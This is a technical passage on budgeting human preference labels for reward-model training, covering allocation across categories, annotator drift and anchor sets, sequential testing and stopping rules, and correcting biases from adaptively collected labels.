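Neyman allocation can save many labels when some results vary far more than others, but the variability of preference labels rarely differs that much between categories. If 50% of people prefer the thorough answer in one category, the standard deviation is 0.50, and if 30% or 70% prefer it in another, the standard deviation is 0.46. Neyman allocation would give the two categories 52% and 48% of the labels. Compared with an even split, this would save 0.2% of the labels needed to measure the difference between them, or about seven labels ($14) out of 3,600.

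The saving rises to 13% if opinion is evenly divided in one category and 95% of people agree in the other. But a team that already knows a category is so one-sided has little reason to buy many labels for it.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive a more general rule for ranking language models by human preference. The best probability of labelling a comparison is proportional to

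influence on the ranking × standard deviation of the label / √cost

The team sets a minimum probability for each kind of comparison so that none is dropped. In tests on artificial data with a budget of 2,000 labels, the rule reduced the average squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random collection, depending on the type of ranking score. The uncertainty intervals overlapped in every case, so the gains could be due to chance.

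Under the formula, if labels in one category cost four times as much as in another, that category should get half as many. With prices of $2 and $8 and two categories that matter equally, this saves 10% of the budget compared with buying equal numbers. A team with old data might save more by shifting spending away from categories that already have far more usable old labels than others.

### Splitting 3,600 labels three ways

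Suppose the team's 50 topics fall into three categories. Everyday questions have plenty of old labels and little drift, coding has few old labels, and the guidelines on health have changed since last year. The team wants to know, for each topic, the share of people who prefer thorough answers, and every topic matters equally.

The formula for estimating many quantities at once gives the number of new labels that each topic's old labels are worth. If all new labels cost the same, the average squared error is smallest when that number plus the number of new labels bought is the same for every topic.

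| | Everyday questions | Coding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Old labels | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Typical bias of the old labels | 3 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| Worth in new labels | 6,690 | 740 | 240 |
| New labels if every topic gets 72 | 2,160 | 720 | 720 |
| New labels in the best split | 70 | 1,520 | 2,010 |
| Best split if each category gets at least 15% | 540 | 1,280 | 1,780 |

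Giving every topic 72 new labels leaves a typical error of 3.7 points, and the best split reduces it to 3.3. The team would need about 5,400 new labels to reach 3.3 if it divided them evenly among topics, so the best split saves 1,800 labels, or $3,600, compared with $14 from Neyman allocation in the earlier example.

Price can change the split a lot. If only programmers could judge the coding answers and they charged $8 per label, the best split of the same $7,200 would buy about 390 coding labels instead of 1,520, and still about 2,000 health labels.

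These figures depend on the assumed biases, and under the best split the team has almost no chance of discovering that one of those biases is wrong. Seventy labels on everyday questions is about two per topic. If the old labels there were off by 10 points instead of 3, the old data would be worth about 730 new labels instead of 6,690, and the team could not detect this from two new labels per topic. The ECMO trial had the same problem, with only one control patient.

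A minimum share for each category fixes this. With 540 labels on everyday questions, a typical bias of 10 points would raise the average squared gap between old and new shares by about 2.7 standard errors, so the team would probably notice the bias. If the original assumptions were right, reserving 15% for each category raises the typical error by only about 0.01 points.

### When the annotators change between rounds

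If annotators or guidelines change between rounds, the team can mistake the effect of that change for a difference between the things it is comparing. For example, the team might want to know whether labels on its own policy's answers are more informative than labels on an outside model's answers. If it counts how often annotators contradict the reward model as a rough measure, a change of annotators or guidelines could distort the comparison.

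In round one, a team buys 300 labels on each of two sources, the policy and an outside model. Annotators disagree with the reward model on 41% of the policy's comparisons and 39% of the outside model's. Because of this small gap, in round two the team buys 540 labels on the policy's answers and 60 on the outside model's. New guidelines in that round raise the rate of disagreement to 50% for both sources. Combining the two rounds gives 46.8% for the policy and 40.8% for the outside model. The gap has grown from two points to six, although the sources tied in round two. If the team shifts more labels to the policy, another change in the guidelines could widen this false gap again.

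Robertson and colleagues report a simulation of this problem with two equally good treatments and 100 patients, who entered in groups of ten. A standard test should find a false difference about 5% of the time. When success rates rose by 24 points during the trial, a rule designed to benefit patients produced false differences almost 25% of the time. With a variant of Thompson sampling, the rate was about 9% without a trend and almost 15% with one. A rule designed to preserve power kept the rate just above 5%, perhaps because it kept the treatment groups more equal in size.

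That simulation study considered only changes larger than about 25 points a serious concern. A new vendor is unlikely to shift a whole dataset that much, but a rewritten guideline could do so for a single subject such as self-harm. A team with thousands of labels should also worry about smaller changes than would matter in a trial with 100 patients, because random variation is less likely to hide a false difference in a larger sample.

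Comparing the two sources within each round removes the problem in the example, since the leads are then two points and zero. This only works if both sources appear in every round, so when the team retrains its policy, it should include some of the previous policy's answers in the next round and shuffle them among the new ones. If annotators contradict the reward model more often on the new answers than on the old ones in the same sessions, the cause is the new answers. If the disagreement rate rises equally for both, the annotators or their instructions have probably changed.

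### An equal start and an anchor set

The next trial to use the urn rule after ECMO, a study of the antidepressant fluoxetine, began with ordinary randomization to avoid ending up with too few controls. The team can do the same by dividing its first 900 labels equally among the categories, 300 each. In health, that is 30 labels per topic. A typical bias of 10 points would raise the average squared gap between old and new shares by about 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonably clear evidence that the old health labels have drifted. A bias of three points would be indistinguishable from none. The first round can therefore identify a category with severe drift, but the team still has to rely on judgement for the others.

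An equal first round also fits the plan with a minimum share. The team would then buy 240 more labels on everyday questions to reach 540, 980 more on coding to reach 1,280, and 1,480 more on health to reach 1,780.

Annotators label a fixed set of comparisons, the anchor set, again in every round to reveal drift in their judgement. The team can draw this set from the 600 old comparisons it relabelled in its audit. The audit already provides a first reading, and relabelling a random 200 of the 600 in each of the next three rounds would cost $1,200.

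Two hundred comparisons can detect only large shifts. If a third of verdicts change through ordinary inconsistency, the net movement towards longer answers has a standard error of about four points, so a shift of less than eight points between two readings could be chance. A team that expects drift on one subject should include extra anchors on it and analyse them separately.

The team should mix the anchors in with ordinary comparisons and never show an annotator the same one twice, since people may remember what they chose. The anchors should also stay out of the training data, because testing a reward model on comparisons it was trained on would overstate its accuracy. As the policy changes, the answers in the anchors become less like the ones it currently produces, so the team can replace a quarter of the anchors each round and use the rest to link one round to the next.

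The team should write down its rule for moving the labelling budget before it sees the results. International draft guidance on adaptive trials, published by the FDA, the US medicines regulator, warns that people who know the interim results may change their behaviour in ways no analysis can correct. It recommends keeping those results from the people who run the trial. A vendor likewise doesn't need to know which source of answers is ahead. The team should also record the probability it gave each comparison of being chosen, for use in later estimates.

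### How many rounds to run

The best-known published pipelines collected data in many rounds. Lambert mentions 14 for Llama 2 in 2023. Meta had more than a million labels to spread over those rounds, so each could be large enough to be informative. If the team divided 3,600 labels into 14 rounds, each round would have about 86 labels per category. The share preferring thorough answers in a category would then have a standard error of more than five percentage points, so the team would mostly be reacting to noise. With four rounds of 900 labels, the standard error is 2.9 points after a round split equally among the categories.

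Theory also suggests that a few well-timed updates can be enough. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose waiting until the accumulated information has grown by a fixed proportion before collecting labels and updating the reward model. With one unknown quantity and an update whenever the information doubles, a team might update after 450, 900, 1,800 and 3,600 labels. Ten times as many labels would need only three or four more updates. The guarantee on the total shortfall during learning is about 41% looser than with constant updating, but people can label each batch in parallel.

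The result doesn't give a number of rounds for a real reward model, because the limit on the number of updates also grows with the number of features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with artificial preferences. The method matched the performance of training on the true reward, and choosing comparisons by optimal design reduced the number of labels it needed.

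Experiments with language models have had mixed results with small batches. Small batches helped in Shen and colleagues' tests, where a reward model supplied the labels. They made no difference to Liu and colleagues' best method on human labels, but those labels already existed and the answers didn't change between batches. No published experiment appears to have varied the number of rounds while people labelled new answers from a changing policy.

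The vendor's schedule may determine whether the team can move its budget between rounds. Lambert writes that buyers must book labelling weeks ahead in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding, and can't always postpone an order. The team therefore can't triple its coding order on a Friday and expect the labels the following week. It could agree on a range for each category in the contract, such as 200 to 500 coding labels a week, and adjust its orders within that range.

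Results will also arrive late because the team needs time to retrain its reward model and check the labels. In clinical trials, according to Robertson and colleagues, several rules lose almost no power to delays if more than 60% of the results are in by the time the last patient joins. The team could plan round three using all the results from round one and whatever has arrived from round two.

Four weekly rounds of 900 labels would be a reasonable plan. The team would split the first round equally, then change the split after it and perhaps once more. It could retrain the policy after the second round, so that half of the labels cover the newer answers, and include some of the previous policy's answers in the third. More frequent changes would keep the answers more current but leave fewer labels after each change to check whether it had worked.

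## Deciding when to stop

After each weekly round of 900 labels, the team can order another round or stop buying. It could stop because the new labels add nothing to the old ones, because the next batch would cost more than it is worth, or because the model is already good enough. These reasons need separate rules because one can apply when the others don't. For example, the model can already be good enough even when another batch would be worth more than its price, or when new labels are far better than old ones.

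### Testing whether new labels help

Suppose the team has 1,800 new labels after two rounds. It trains one reward model on the old labels alone and another on the old and new labels together, then leaves both unchanged. To find out which predicts people's choices better, it needs fresh verdicts on the current policy's answers. A verdict helps only where the two models pick different answers, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The team can run both models on unlabelled comparisons and pay for verdicts only where they disagree.

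Suppose the models disagree on 15% of comparisons and the new labels make the reward model 3 percentage points more accurate. People should then side with the newer model in 60% of the disagreements. A test with 260 verdicts on disagreements, costing $520, would have a 90% chance of detecting this, and a 5% chance of finding a difference if there were none. With randomly chosen comparisons, the same precision would take about 1,730 verdicts.

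This test shows whether the new labels add anything to the old ones. To learn whether a new label is better than an old one, the team would train one model on new labels and the other on the same number of old labels, such as 1,800 of each.

### The cost of peeking

If the verdicts arrive in batches, the team will be tempted to test after each one, but every extra test raises the chance of a false positive. If the new labels make no difference and the team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. It is about 8% with two batches and 19% with ten. The problem is well known, but Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) note in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that companies often monitor online experiments continuously with methods meant for a single test.

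Clinical trials deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The usual measure of evidence for n verdicts is

z = (share siding with the newer model − 0.5) × 2√n

A single test at the 5% level requires z above 1.96 or below −1.96. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same higher limit at every look. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed limits that start very high and fall with each look. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives their limit at look j of K as c√(K/j), where c depends on the number of looks and the permitted error. The table shows both rules for five looks, with the same 5% and 90% chances as the single test.

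| Rule | Limit on z | Most verdicts needed | Average if 60% side with the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.96 | 260 | 260 |
| Pocock | 2.41 at every look | 315 | 180 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04 | 270 | 195 |

Under Pocock's rule, the test would end at the first look if 42 of 63 verdicts favoured the newer model. O'Brien and Fleming's rule would require 44 of 54. In a simulated drug trial with three looks, *An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions* (2025) found that O'Brien-Fleming limits needed fewer patients on average when the drug's effect was small, and Pocock limits needed fewer when it was large. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) reports that the extra cost of more looks rises sharply between two and four stages and more slowly after that.

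For the team, the two rules differ by at most $90. If the vendor can deliver all 260 verdicts within a few days, the team should wait and test once. Early looks are useful if the verdicts arrive gradually during the weekly rounds, because each week of waiting may commit another $1,800 to labels that don't help. O'Brien-Fleming limits are probably the better choice then, since they add little to the maximum and make it very hard for one lucky batch to decide the result.

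Both rules assume equal batches and a fixed number of looks. Error spending, introduced by Lan and DeMets in 1983 and described in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), allows a more flexible schedule. The team decides in advance how much of its 5% error it may use by the time each fraction of the verdicts arrives, and works out each limit from that. A schedule that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's uses 0.3 percentage points by the halfway mark, while one that imitates Pocock's uses 3.1. If the vendor delivers 80 verdicts one week and 30 the next, the total error stays at 5%, provided the team doesn't use the results to decide when to look.

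### Intervals that stay valid at any time

A confidence sequence removes that restriction. It is a series of intervals, one after each verdict, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The team can therefore stop for any reason and still trust the latest interval. One of Howard and colleagues' formulas, adapted to verdicts that count as 0 or 1, is

share ± 0.85 × √[(log log(2t) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α)) / t]

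where t is the number of verdicts so far, α is the permitted error and the logarithms are natural. With 315 verdicts and α = 0.05, the margin is 11.4 points, about twice that of an ordinary interval. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity is essential. A version that needs a computer stays within twice the ordinary width over a huge range of sample sizes.

Much of the extra width pays for the right to continue forever, which a team with $20,000 doesn't need. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, construct intervals that hold at every look between a chosen first sample size and a chosen last one. In the simplest version the margin is

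c × standard deviation / √t

where c depends only on the ratio of the last sample size to the first. If the ratio is 1, there is a single look and c is the usual 1.96. For looks at any time between 63 and 315 verdicts, a ratio of 5, c is about 2.7.

| Method | When the team may look | Margin after 315 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | Once | 5.5 points |
| O'Brien-Fleming | At five planned times | 5.7 points |
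| Pocock | At five planned times | 6.8 points |
| Confidence horizon | Any time from 63 to 315 verdicts | 7.7 points |
| Confidence sequence (formula above) | Any time, without limit | 11.4 points |

If the observed share stayed at 60%, an ordinary interval would exclude 50% after 97 verdicts, the confidence horizon after about 185 and the confidence sequence after about 415. The horizon suits a team that has a spending cap and checks results continuously. It relies on a large-sample approximation, so the first check should not come too early. In a simulation by Mathis and Waudby-Smith that used earlier results to choose which of six treatments to test next, the intervals for some treatments covered the true value slightly less than 95% of the time.

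All these methods work best when the quantity they estimate stays the same from one look to the next. If the team retrains its reward models halfway through, the share of verdicts becomes an average over different pairs of models. Some of the methods can estimate that average correctly, but it doesn't describe the team's current models, so both models have to stay frozen during the test.

### What drug regulators require

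Regulators face the same temptations with far more at stake. Their main guidance on adaptive trials is the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US edition of a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for regulators and drug companies. ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that ICH adopted a different guideline at its June 2026 meeting, and the European regulator, EMA, still asks for input on its page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies object in particular to having to justify choosing an adaptive design at all.

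Under the draft, sponsors should fix the number and timing of interim analyses, the stopping rules and the statistical methods before the trial begins. Interim results should go to an independent committee and be kept from the people running the trial. Even a change of plan can reveal these results, because someone who knows the rule for enlarging a trial can use the new size to work out the result that triggered the change.

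A labelling team can easily follow most of this. Its written rule for moving the budget can also state when it will check the results and which results would make it stop. One person who doesn't manage the vendor can analyse the results. If the size of each order depends on the results, the team can choose from two or three fixed sizes, so that the size reveals little about them. The FDA also wants sponsors that stop a trial early to report two analyses, one using the data available at the decision and one including data that arrived later. A labelling team will usually have some labels in progress when it stops, and if these favour the opposite decision, it should find out why before acting.

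### Forecasting the next batch

New labels can be better than old ones and still not be worth their price. The value of information from a batch of labels is how much better the team expects to do with it than without it, and the team should buy the batch only if this value exceeds the cost. The main benefit of training labels is a better policy, so the team needs to forecast how much the policy will improve.

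A team can estimate how much additional labels would help by using the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted to their experiments, w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b), where w(n) is the policy's win rate against its starting model after n new labels. Suppose the policy wins 60% of comparisons after 2,000 labels and 65% after 4,000. These results make b about 0.19 and a about 630. The loss rate has fallen from 40% to 35%, a factor of 0.875, and the curve applies the same factor each time the number of labels doubles. It therefore predicts a loss rate of 30.6% at 8,000 labels and 26.8% at 16,000.

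| New labels | Win rate | Cost of the step | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% (measured) | | |
| 4,000 | 65% (measured) | $4,000 | $800 |
| 8,000 | 69.4% (forecast) | $8,000 | $1,830 |
| 16,000 | 73.2% (forecast) | $16,000 | $4,180 |

Each doubling costs twice as much as the one before and brings a smaller gain, so the price of each point of win rate more than doubles every time. The team can't afford the next doubling. After paying for its audit, its anchors, 4,000 labels, the reward-model test and 500 verdicts for each of the two win rates, it has about $5,800 left. This would buy 2,900 labels and, if the curve is right, raise the win rate to 68.5%, at about $1,660 per point. Whether that is a good price depends on what else the team could do with the money. It should buy the labels if it values a point at $2,500, but if it values a point at only $1,000, it should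 already have stopped.

### How little two measurements reveal

The forecast is much less precise than it looks. With each measured win rate based on 500 verdicts, the forecast's 95% interval is about 60% to 76% at 8,000 labels and 59% to 82% at 16,000. The predicted gain of 4.4 points from doubling the labels could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. Collecting 2,000 verdicts for each win rate would narrow that range to between 2 and 7 points, but the verdicts would cost $8,000 in total, as much as the labels themselves.

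Asghari and colleagues could draw smoother curves because their simulator gave the probability that each answer would win, which is much less noisy than one person's choice. They also had many points per curve. A curve with two unknown constants passes through any two measurements exactly, so the team's two measurements can't show whether the curve has the right shape.

The shape matters a lot. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition*, show that for a standard class of classifiers, the error above the best achievable level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If win rates behaved this way, the same two measurements would give

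w(n) = 0.70 − 200 / n

and the win rate would be 67.5% at 8,000 labels, 68.75% at 16,000 and never above 70%. The team's last $5,800 would then buy only 2.1 points, at $2,760 each. At a value of $2,500 per point, the purchase is worthwhile under one curve and a mistake under the other.

Neither curve is clearly right for preference labels. Asghari and colleagues found continued gains from more labels, but they cite a 2024 study in which far more preference data brought only insignificant improvement. Wolf and colleagues saw gains flatten after three rounds. Buying one more round of 900 labels wouldn't settle the question, because the two curves predict gains of 1.3 and 0.9 points, a difference too small for the team to detect.

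The team can add points to its learning curve without buying more training labels by training reward models on random subsets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of its new labels, together with the old ones, and testing them all on the same held-out verdicts. If accuracy has barely changed since 1,000 labels, a large improvement at 8,000 is unlikely. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a policy trains, so a rising curve is weaker evidence for buying more labels than a flat curve is for stopping.

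### When another verdict can't change the choice

Some labels go towards choosing between models. A verdict used this way has value only if it might change the choice. Suppose the team's best policy leads a rival by an estimated d points, with a standard error of s. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, use an upper limit on what any further verdicts could be worth:

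(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

With a lead of 3 points and a standard error of 2, the limit is 0.3 points. At $2,500 per point, perfect knowledge of which policy is better would be worth at most about $760, the cost of 380 verdicts. With a lead of 1 point and a standard error of 3, the limit is 1.1 points, or about $2,700. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, perfect knowledge in the first case is worth only about 0.06 points, or $150, well below the limit. The team can therefore safely stop when the limit falls below the cost of a useful number of verdicts, and often could have stopped sooner.

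Zhang and colleagues built this into PORTAL, a program that shares a small label budget among several ways of adjusting an image classifier as its inputs change. Each label tests every candidate at once. PORTAL stops when the remaining labels could not change which candidate is ahead, or when the limit falls below the price of a label. On one set of corrupted images, PORTAL and a similar method both reached about 79.2% accuracy, but PORTAL used 612 labels and the other method used 7,065. However, one fixed adjustment reached 79.7% with no labels, so buying none would have been best in that case.

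On another dataset, where images arrived grouped by class, the unadjusted classifier scored 50.9%. The same kind of fixed adjustment lowered that to 22.6%, while PORTAL reached only 51.3%. PORTAL's labels were useful mainly for avoiding a bad choice of adjustment.

PORTAL reuses old labels to save money, which works only while they still describe the current inputs. It therefore makes periodic checks with new labels to find out when past evidence needs refreshing. Stale evidence can do more harm as it accumulates. If the better candidate leads by Δ, biased labels shift the apparent lead by b, and a single label has standard deviation σ, the chance of choosing the worse candidate after m labels is

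Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose people today would prefer policy A in 52% of comparisons, but verdicts collected under last year's guidelines favour policy B by the same margin. With 100 of those verdicts, the team picks the worse policy 66% of the time. With 2,500 it does so 98% of the time.

The team's anchor set can serve as the periodic check. If the anchors show a shift on health questions, the team should exclude its earlier health verdicts when it compares policies, but keep those on other subjects. PORTAL's tests involved classifiers and images with known correct labels, so they don't show how often a labelling team should check. Refreshing the anchors every round, as the team already plans, seems reasonable.

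### Deciding that the model is good enough

A team that plans to stop once the model is good enough must define "good enough" in advance. If it wants a policy that beats the starting model at least 60% of the time, it should require the lower end of the confidence interval for the win rate to reach 60%. A measured win rate of 60% would not be enough, since the true rate could easily be 57%.

Each retrained policy is a new candidate with its own verdicts, so the limits for repeated looks at one quantity don't apply, but the chance of passing at least one policy wrongly still grows with each test. If four successive policies are all exactly at the target and the team tests each at the 5% level, that chance is about 19%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With two tests at 2.5% each, a win rate of 65% from 500 verdicts has a lower limit of 60.8%, so the policy trained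 on 4,000 labels would pass. The measured 65% is probably a little too high, because a policy is more likely to pass when chance has raised its measured win rate.

The overall result can pass even when results on an important topic are poor. The FDA warns that stopping a clinical trial early leaves less information about safety and about particular groups of patients. Similarly, 500 verdicts across the team's 50 topics give an average of only ten per topic. If mistakes about self-harm matter more than mistakes about recipes, the team should set a separate target for self-harm and buy enough verdicts to test it before stopping.

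### Futility and harm

A futility rule ends a test or a purchase that has little chance of success. In the test of the two reward models with O'Brien-Fleming limits, the newer model needs 152 of 270 verdicts at the last look. If the verdicts are split 108 to 108 after the fourth look, it needs 44 of the last 54. Even if people really side with it 60% of the time, the chance of this is about one in a thousand. The team should stop there and put off the next $1,800 round.

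The same reasoning applies if the team has a target. By the fitted curve, a win rate of 75% would take about 23,000 labels, which would cost $38,000 on top of what the team has spent on the first 4,000. The team could lower the target or change its approach, for example by adding answers from a stronger model. But the interval at 8,000 labels extends to 76%, so the team might still reach the target by then. For drug trials, the FDA recommends nonbinding futility rules, which investigators may override without raising the risk of a false finding. A nonbinding rule suits the team too, because it may have good reasons to continue, such as a new guideline that requires fresh labels on one subject.

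Harm needs a stricter rule, because the reward model's scores can keep rising while the policy's answers get worse. One remedy is to save copies of the policy during training and return to one saved before the decline, although Asghari and colleagues got better results by preventing the decline.

To catch a decline, the team could spend $400 after each policy update to have people compare 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the new policy and one from the previous version. Suppose the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs average to a 70% win rate for the new policy, but people choose it in 104 pairs, or 52%. The interval for the human figure is 45% to 59%, well below the prediction. The team should then stop training against this reward model, because its score has risen without a matching improvement in people's judgements.

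The team should also go back to the previous policy if people choose the new one in 88 or fewer of the 200 pairs. A result this low would occur about 5% of the time if the two policies were equally good, and about 89% of the time if people's true rate of choosing the new policy had fallen to 40%. The rule would catch a fall to 45% only about four times in ten. A false alarm would do little harm, since the team can buy another 200 verdicts before it discards the new policy.

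A team that stops a training run because of harm may still need to buy labels. The harm usually comes from coverage drift, where the policy gives new kinds of answers that the existing labels don't cover, and fixing it requires labels on those answers. If the team has no money left for them, it has to keep the earlier policy, so it is worth reserving the price of one 900-label round until the last policy has passed its check.

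## Biases that adaptive buying leaves and how to correct them

A team that buys labels adaptively shapes its own data. It uses a selection rule to pick many of the comparisons, uses early results to set how many labels each category gets, and may stop buying after a good result. Each of these choices can bias an estimate in a predictable direction. The team can correct most of the resulting errors, but only if it keeps the right records while buying.

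### When the chosen comparisons are unusually hard

Suppose the team wants to know how often its reward model agrees with people on a pool of 10,000 comparisons. On the 9,000 easy ones the model agrees with people 75% of the time, and on the 1,000 hard ones 55% of the time. The true rate is

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 55% = 73%

A selection rule that favours hard comparisons might label 300 easy comparisons and 300 hard ones. If the model matches 225 of the easy labels and 165 of the hard ones, its measured agreement is 390 out of 600, or 65%. That estimate is eight points too low even though every label is correct, and buying more labels in the same way would not correct it.

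The error is usually in this direction, because selection rules favor comparisons that are difficult for the model. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, found the same effect with image classifiers, whose error rates looked higher on selected images than on the whole pool. (Active learning is training in which a program chooses the examples that people label.) A team that compared its 65% with the 73% from an earlier random sample might wrongly conclude that its old labels were out of date.

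Inverse-probability weighting removes the error by counting each label in proportion to one divided by its chance of being chosen. The easy comparisons had a chance of 300 in 9,000, so each labelled one stands for 30. The hard ones had a chance of 300 in 1,000, so each stands for 3.33. The weighted estimate is

(225 × 30 + 165 × 3.33) / 10,000 = 73%

These are importance weights, like those for old answers, but here the team sets the probabilities and so knows them exactly. The weights reduce precision. The 600 chosen labels measure the overall rate about as precisely as 380 random ones would, because only half of them are for the easy comparisons that make up most of the pool.

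The simple weight needs a small change when a program draws comparisons one at a time from a shrinking pool. Farquhar and colleagues derive a weight for this case:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

The pool holds N comparisons, the team labels M of them, and the program picked this one on draw m with probability q. If every remaining comparison was equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. When N is much larger than M, the formula gives nearly the same result as the simple weight.

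### Why every comparison needs a chance

Weighting cannot correct for comparisons that the rule could never choose. Suppose a rule skips 500 of 10,000 comparisons because the reward model seems certain about them, and the model is wrong on 200 of those. These confident mistakes are the ones a team most needs to find, but the weighted estimate counts none of them, so it makes the model look two percentage points more accurate than it is.

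The D-optimal procedure described earlier has this problem because it always takes the comparison with the highest value, leaving the others no chance of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two fixes. The program can pick at random some fixed share of the time, or it can turn the rule's scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring comparisons are more likely to be chosen but none is impossible. The choice of fix affects later estimates. If the program takes the 640 best comparisons and adds 160 random ones, each of the 640 was certain to be chosen and so represents only itself in the weighted estimate, which then depends almost entirely on the 160. If the probabilities instead rise gradually with the score, the comparisons the rule favors also contribute.

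Very small chances also cause trouble, because a comparison that had one chance in 10,000 of being labelled gets a weight of 10,000. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) studies a program that sees examples one by one, gives each a probability of being labelled and weights the label by the inverse of that probability. The paper proves that the program eventually finds the best model available to it, provided the probability never falls below some minimum. Halving that minimum doubles the margin of error in the guarantee.

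### Evaluation needs the correction and training may not

When Farquhar and colleagues used the same weights in training, the result depended on the model. For linear regression, the weights brought the fitted line close to the one that labels on the whole pool would have given. For a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified images of handwritten digits, the weights made the results slightly worse, even though they gave better estimates of the network's error.

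This happens because two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error looks too low. Selection fills the training set with hard examples, which makes the error look too high. Removing the selection bias leaves nothing to offset the overfitting bias. Linear regression can hardly overfit, so the selection bias had almost nothing to offset there.

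Flexibility also matters because a model that can represent people's preferences correctly can learn them from an unusual sample, since selecting comparisons changes which ones people label but not which answer they prefer. A model that is too simple fits best on the comparisons most common in its training data, as with the straight line fitted to last year's answer lengths.

A large reward model trained on a few thousand labels is more like the neural network than the linear model, so the team can probably train it without the corrective weights. But the experiments used small image classifiers trained from scratch, whereas a reward model has already been pretrained. The team could check by training one version with the weights and one without, then comparing them on random held-out labels. A linear probe, or the Bradley-Terry scores in a ranking of models, is closer to the linear model,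 so the weights are more likely to help there.

The advice is firmer for evaluation, because a finished model can't overfit labels it never trained on. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* simulated four rules for choosing which pairs of language models people compare. Without inverse-probability weights, intervals meant to contain the true difference 90% of the time did so only under the rule that chose pairs almost evenly.

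### Averages that start low and stay low

The number of labels can also depend on the results, which biases even a simple average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with only three labels. Sources A and B each get one label, recorded as 1 or 0, and the source with the higher result gets the third, with ties going to A. Suppose the true rate of 1s is 50% for both sources.

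If A starts with a 1, it always gets the third label, which lowers its expected average to 0.75. If A starts with a 0, it gets the third label only when B also started with a 0. This happens half the time and raises A's expected average to 0.25; otherwise the average stays at 0. A's overall expected average is therefore 0.4375, about six points too low, and B's has the same bias. The bias is downward because a high first label is more likely than a low one to be followed by another label, which pulls the average back towards the truth.

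Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula:

bias = −(covariance of the average and the number of labels) / (expected number of labels)

If good results lead to buying more labels, the covariance between the number of labels and their average is positive, and the average is biased downward. There is no bias when the number of labels is fixed.

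The bias is small when rounds are larger. Suppose annotators contradict the reward model on 40% of comparisons from each of two sources. The team labels 300 comparisons from each, then gives 540 of the next 600 labels to the source with the higher contradiction rate so far. On average, each source's pooled rate is about 0.4 percentage points too low, compared with a standard error of roughly two to three points. But averaging over 50 topics reduces the random error without reducing the bias. The uneven split also exaggerates differences between sources. The leader's rate is about 0.6 points too high and the other's is about 1.3 points too low, so the team sees a gap of almost two points between identical sources.

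The team's own plan shifts label purchases towards categories where people seem to have changed their minds, so it will tend to underestimate drift, mostly in categories that looked stable in the first round and got few labels afterwards.

One remedy is to calculate a rate for each round and average the rates with weights fixed in advance, such as one half each. The second round's labels are new, so their average has no bias, whatever the first round showed. In the example, this raises the standard error for the source with few labels from 2.6 points to 3.5, which is a large increase for removing a bias of 0.4. Giving every source a minimum share of the labels makes the increase smaller. To measure the leader's advantage, the team should use only the second round, because the first round's results picked the leader.

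Nie and colleagues also propose a conditional estimator, which finds the true rates that best explain the results given the program's choices. It reduced bias and error in their tests. A simpler alternative they consider is to hold out some labels that never influence how the next ones are allocated.

### Stopping early and picking the winner

Stopping on a good result has the opposite effect and biases the average upward. Shin and colleagues consider someone who collects labels until the first success. If the true rate is 50%, the recorded success rate averages 69%, because the person stops when the record looks best. The same bias arises whenever someone stops buying because the average has crossed an upper limit, whatever that limit is.

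Stopping early can also exaggerate the result of the test comparing the old and new reward models. If people side with the newer model 60% of the time, Pocock's limits end the test at the first of five looks about one time in six, and the observed share in those cases averages about 69%. The team would then be right that the newer model is better but would think its lead was about twice as large as it is.

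Picking the best of several results inflates that result in a similar way. If four policies are equally good and the team measures each win rate with 500 verdicts, the highest measured win rate will be about 2.3 percentage points too high on average.

Shin and colleagues call the earlier result by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners because it applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. Analysts who know only that result may assume that their averages err on the low side. In practice people often stop early and report the winner, and the resulting upward biases can outweigh the downward one. After an early stop, the observed win rate is likely to be too high even with an interval designed for repeated looks. A team that has stopped early and picked the winner can buy a fixed number of new verdicts on that policy and report only those. Two hundred verdicts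 would cost $400 and give the win rate to within seven points.

### No standard correction

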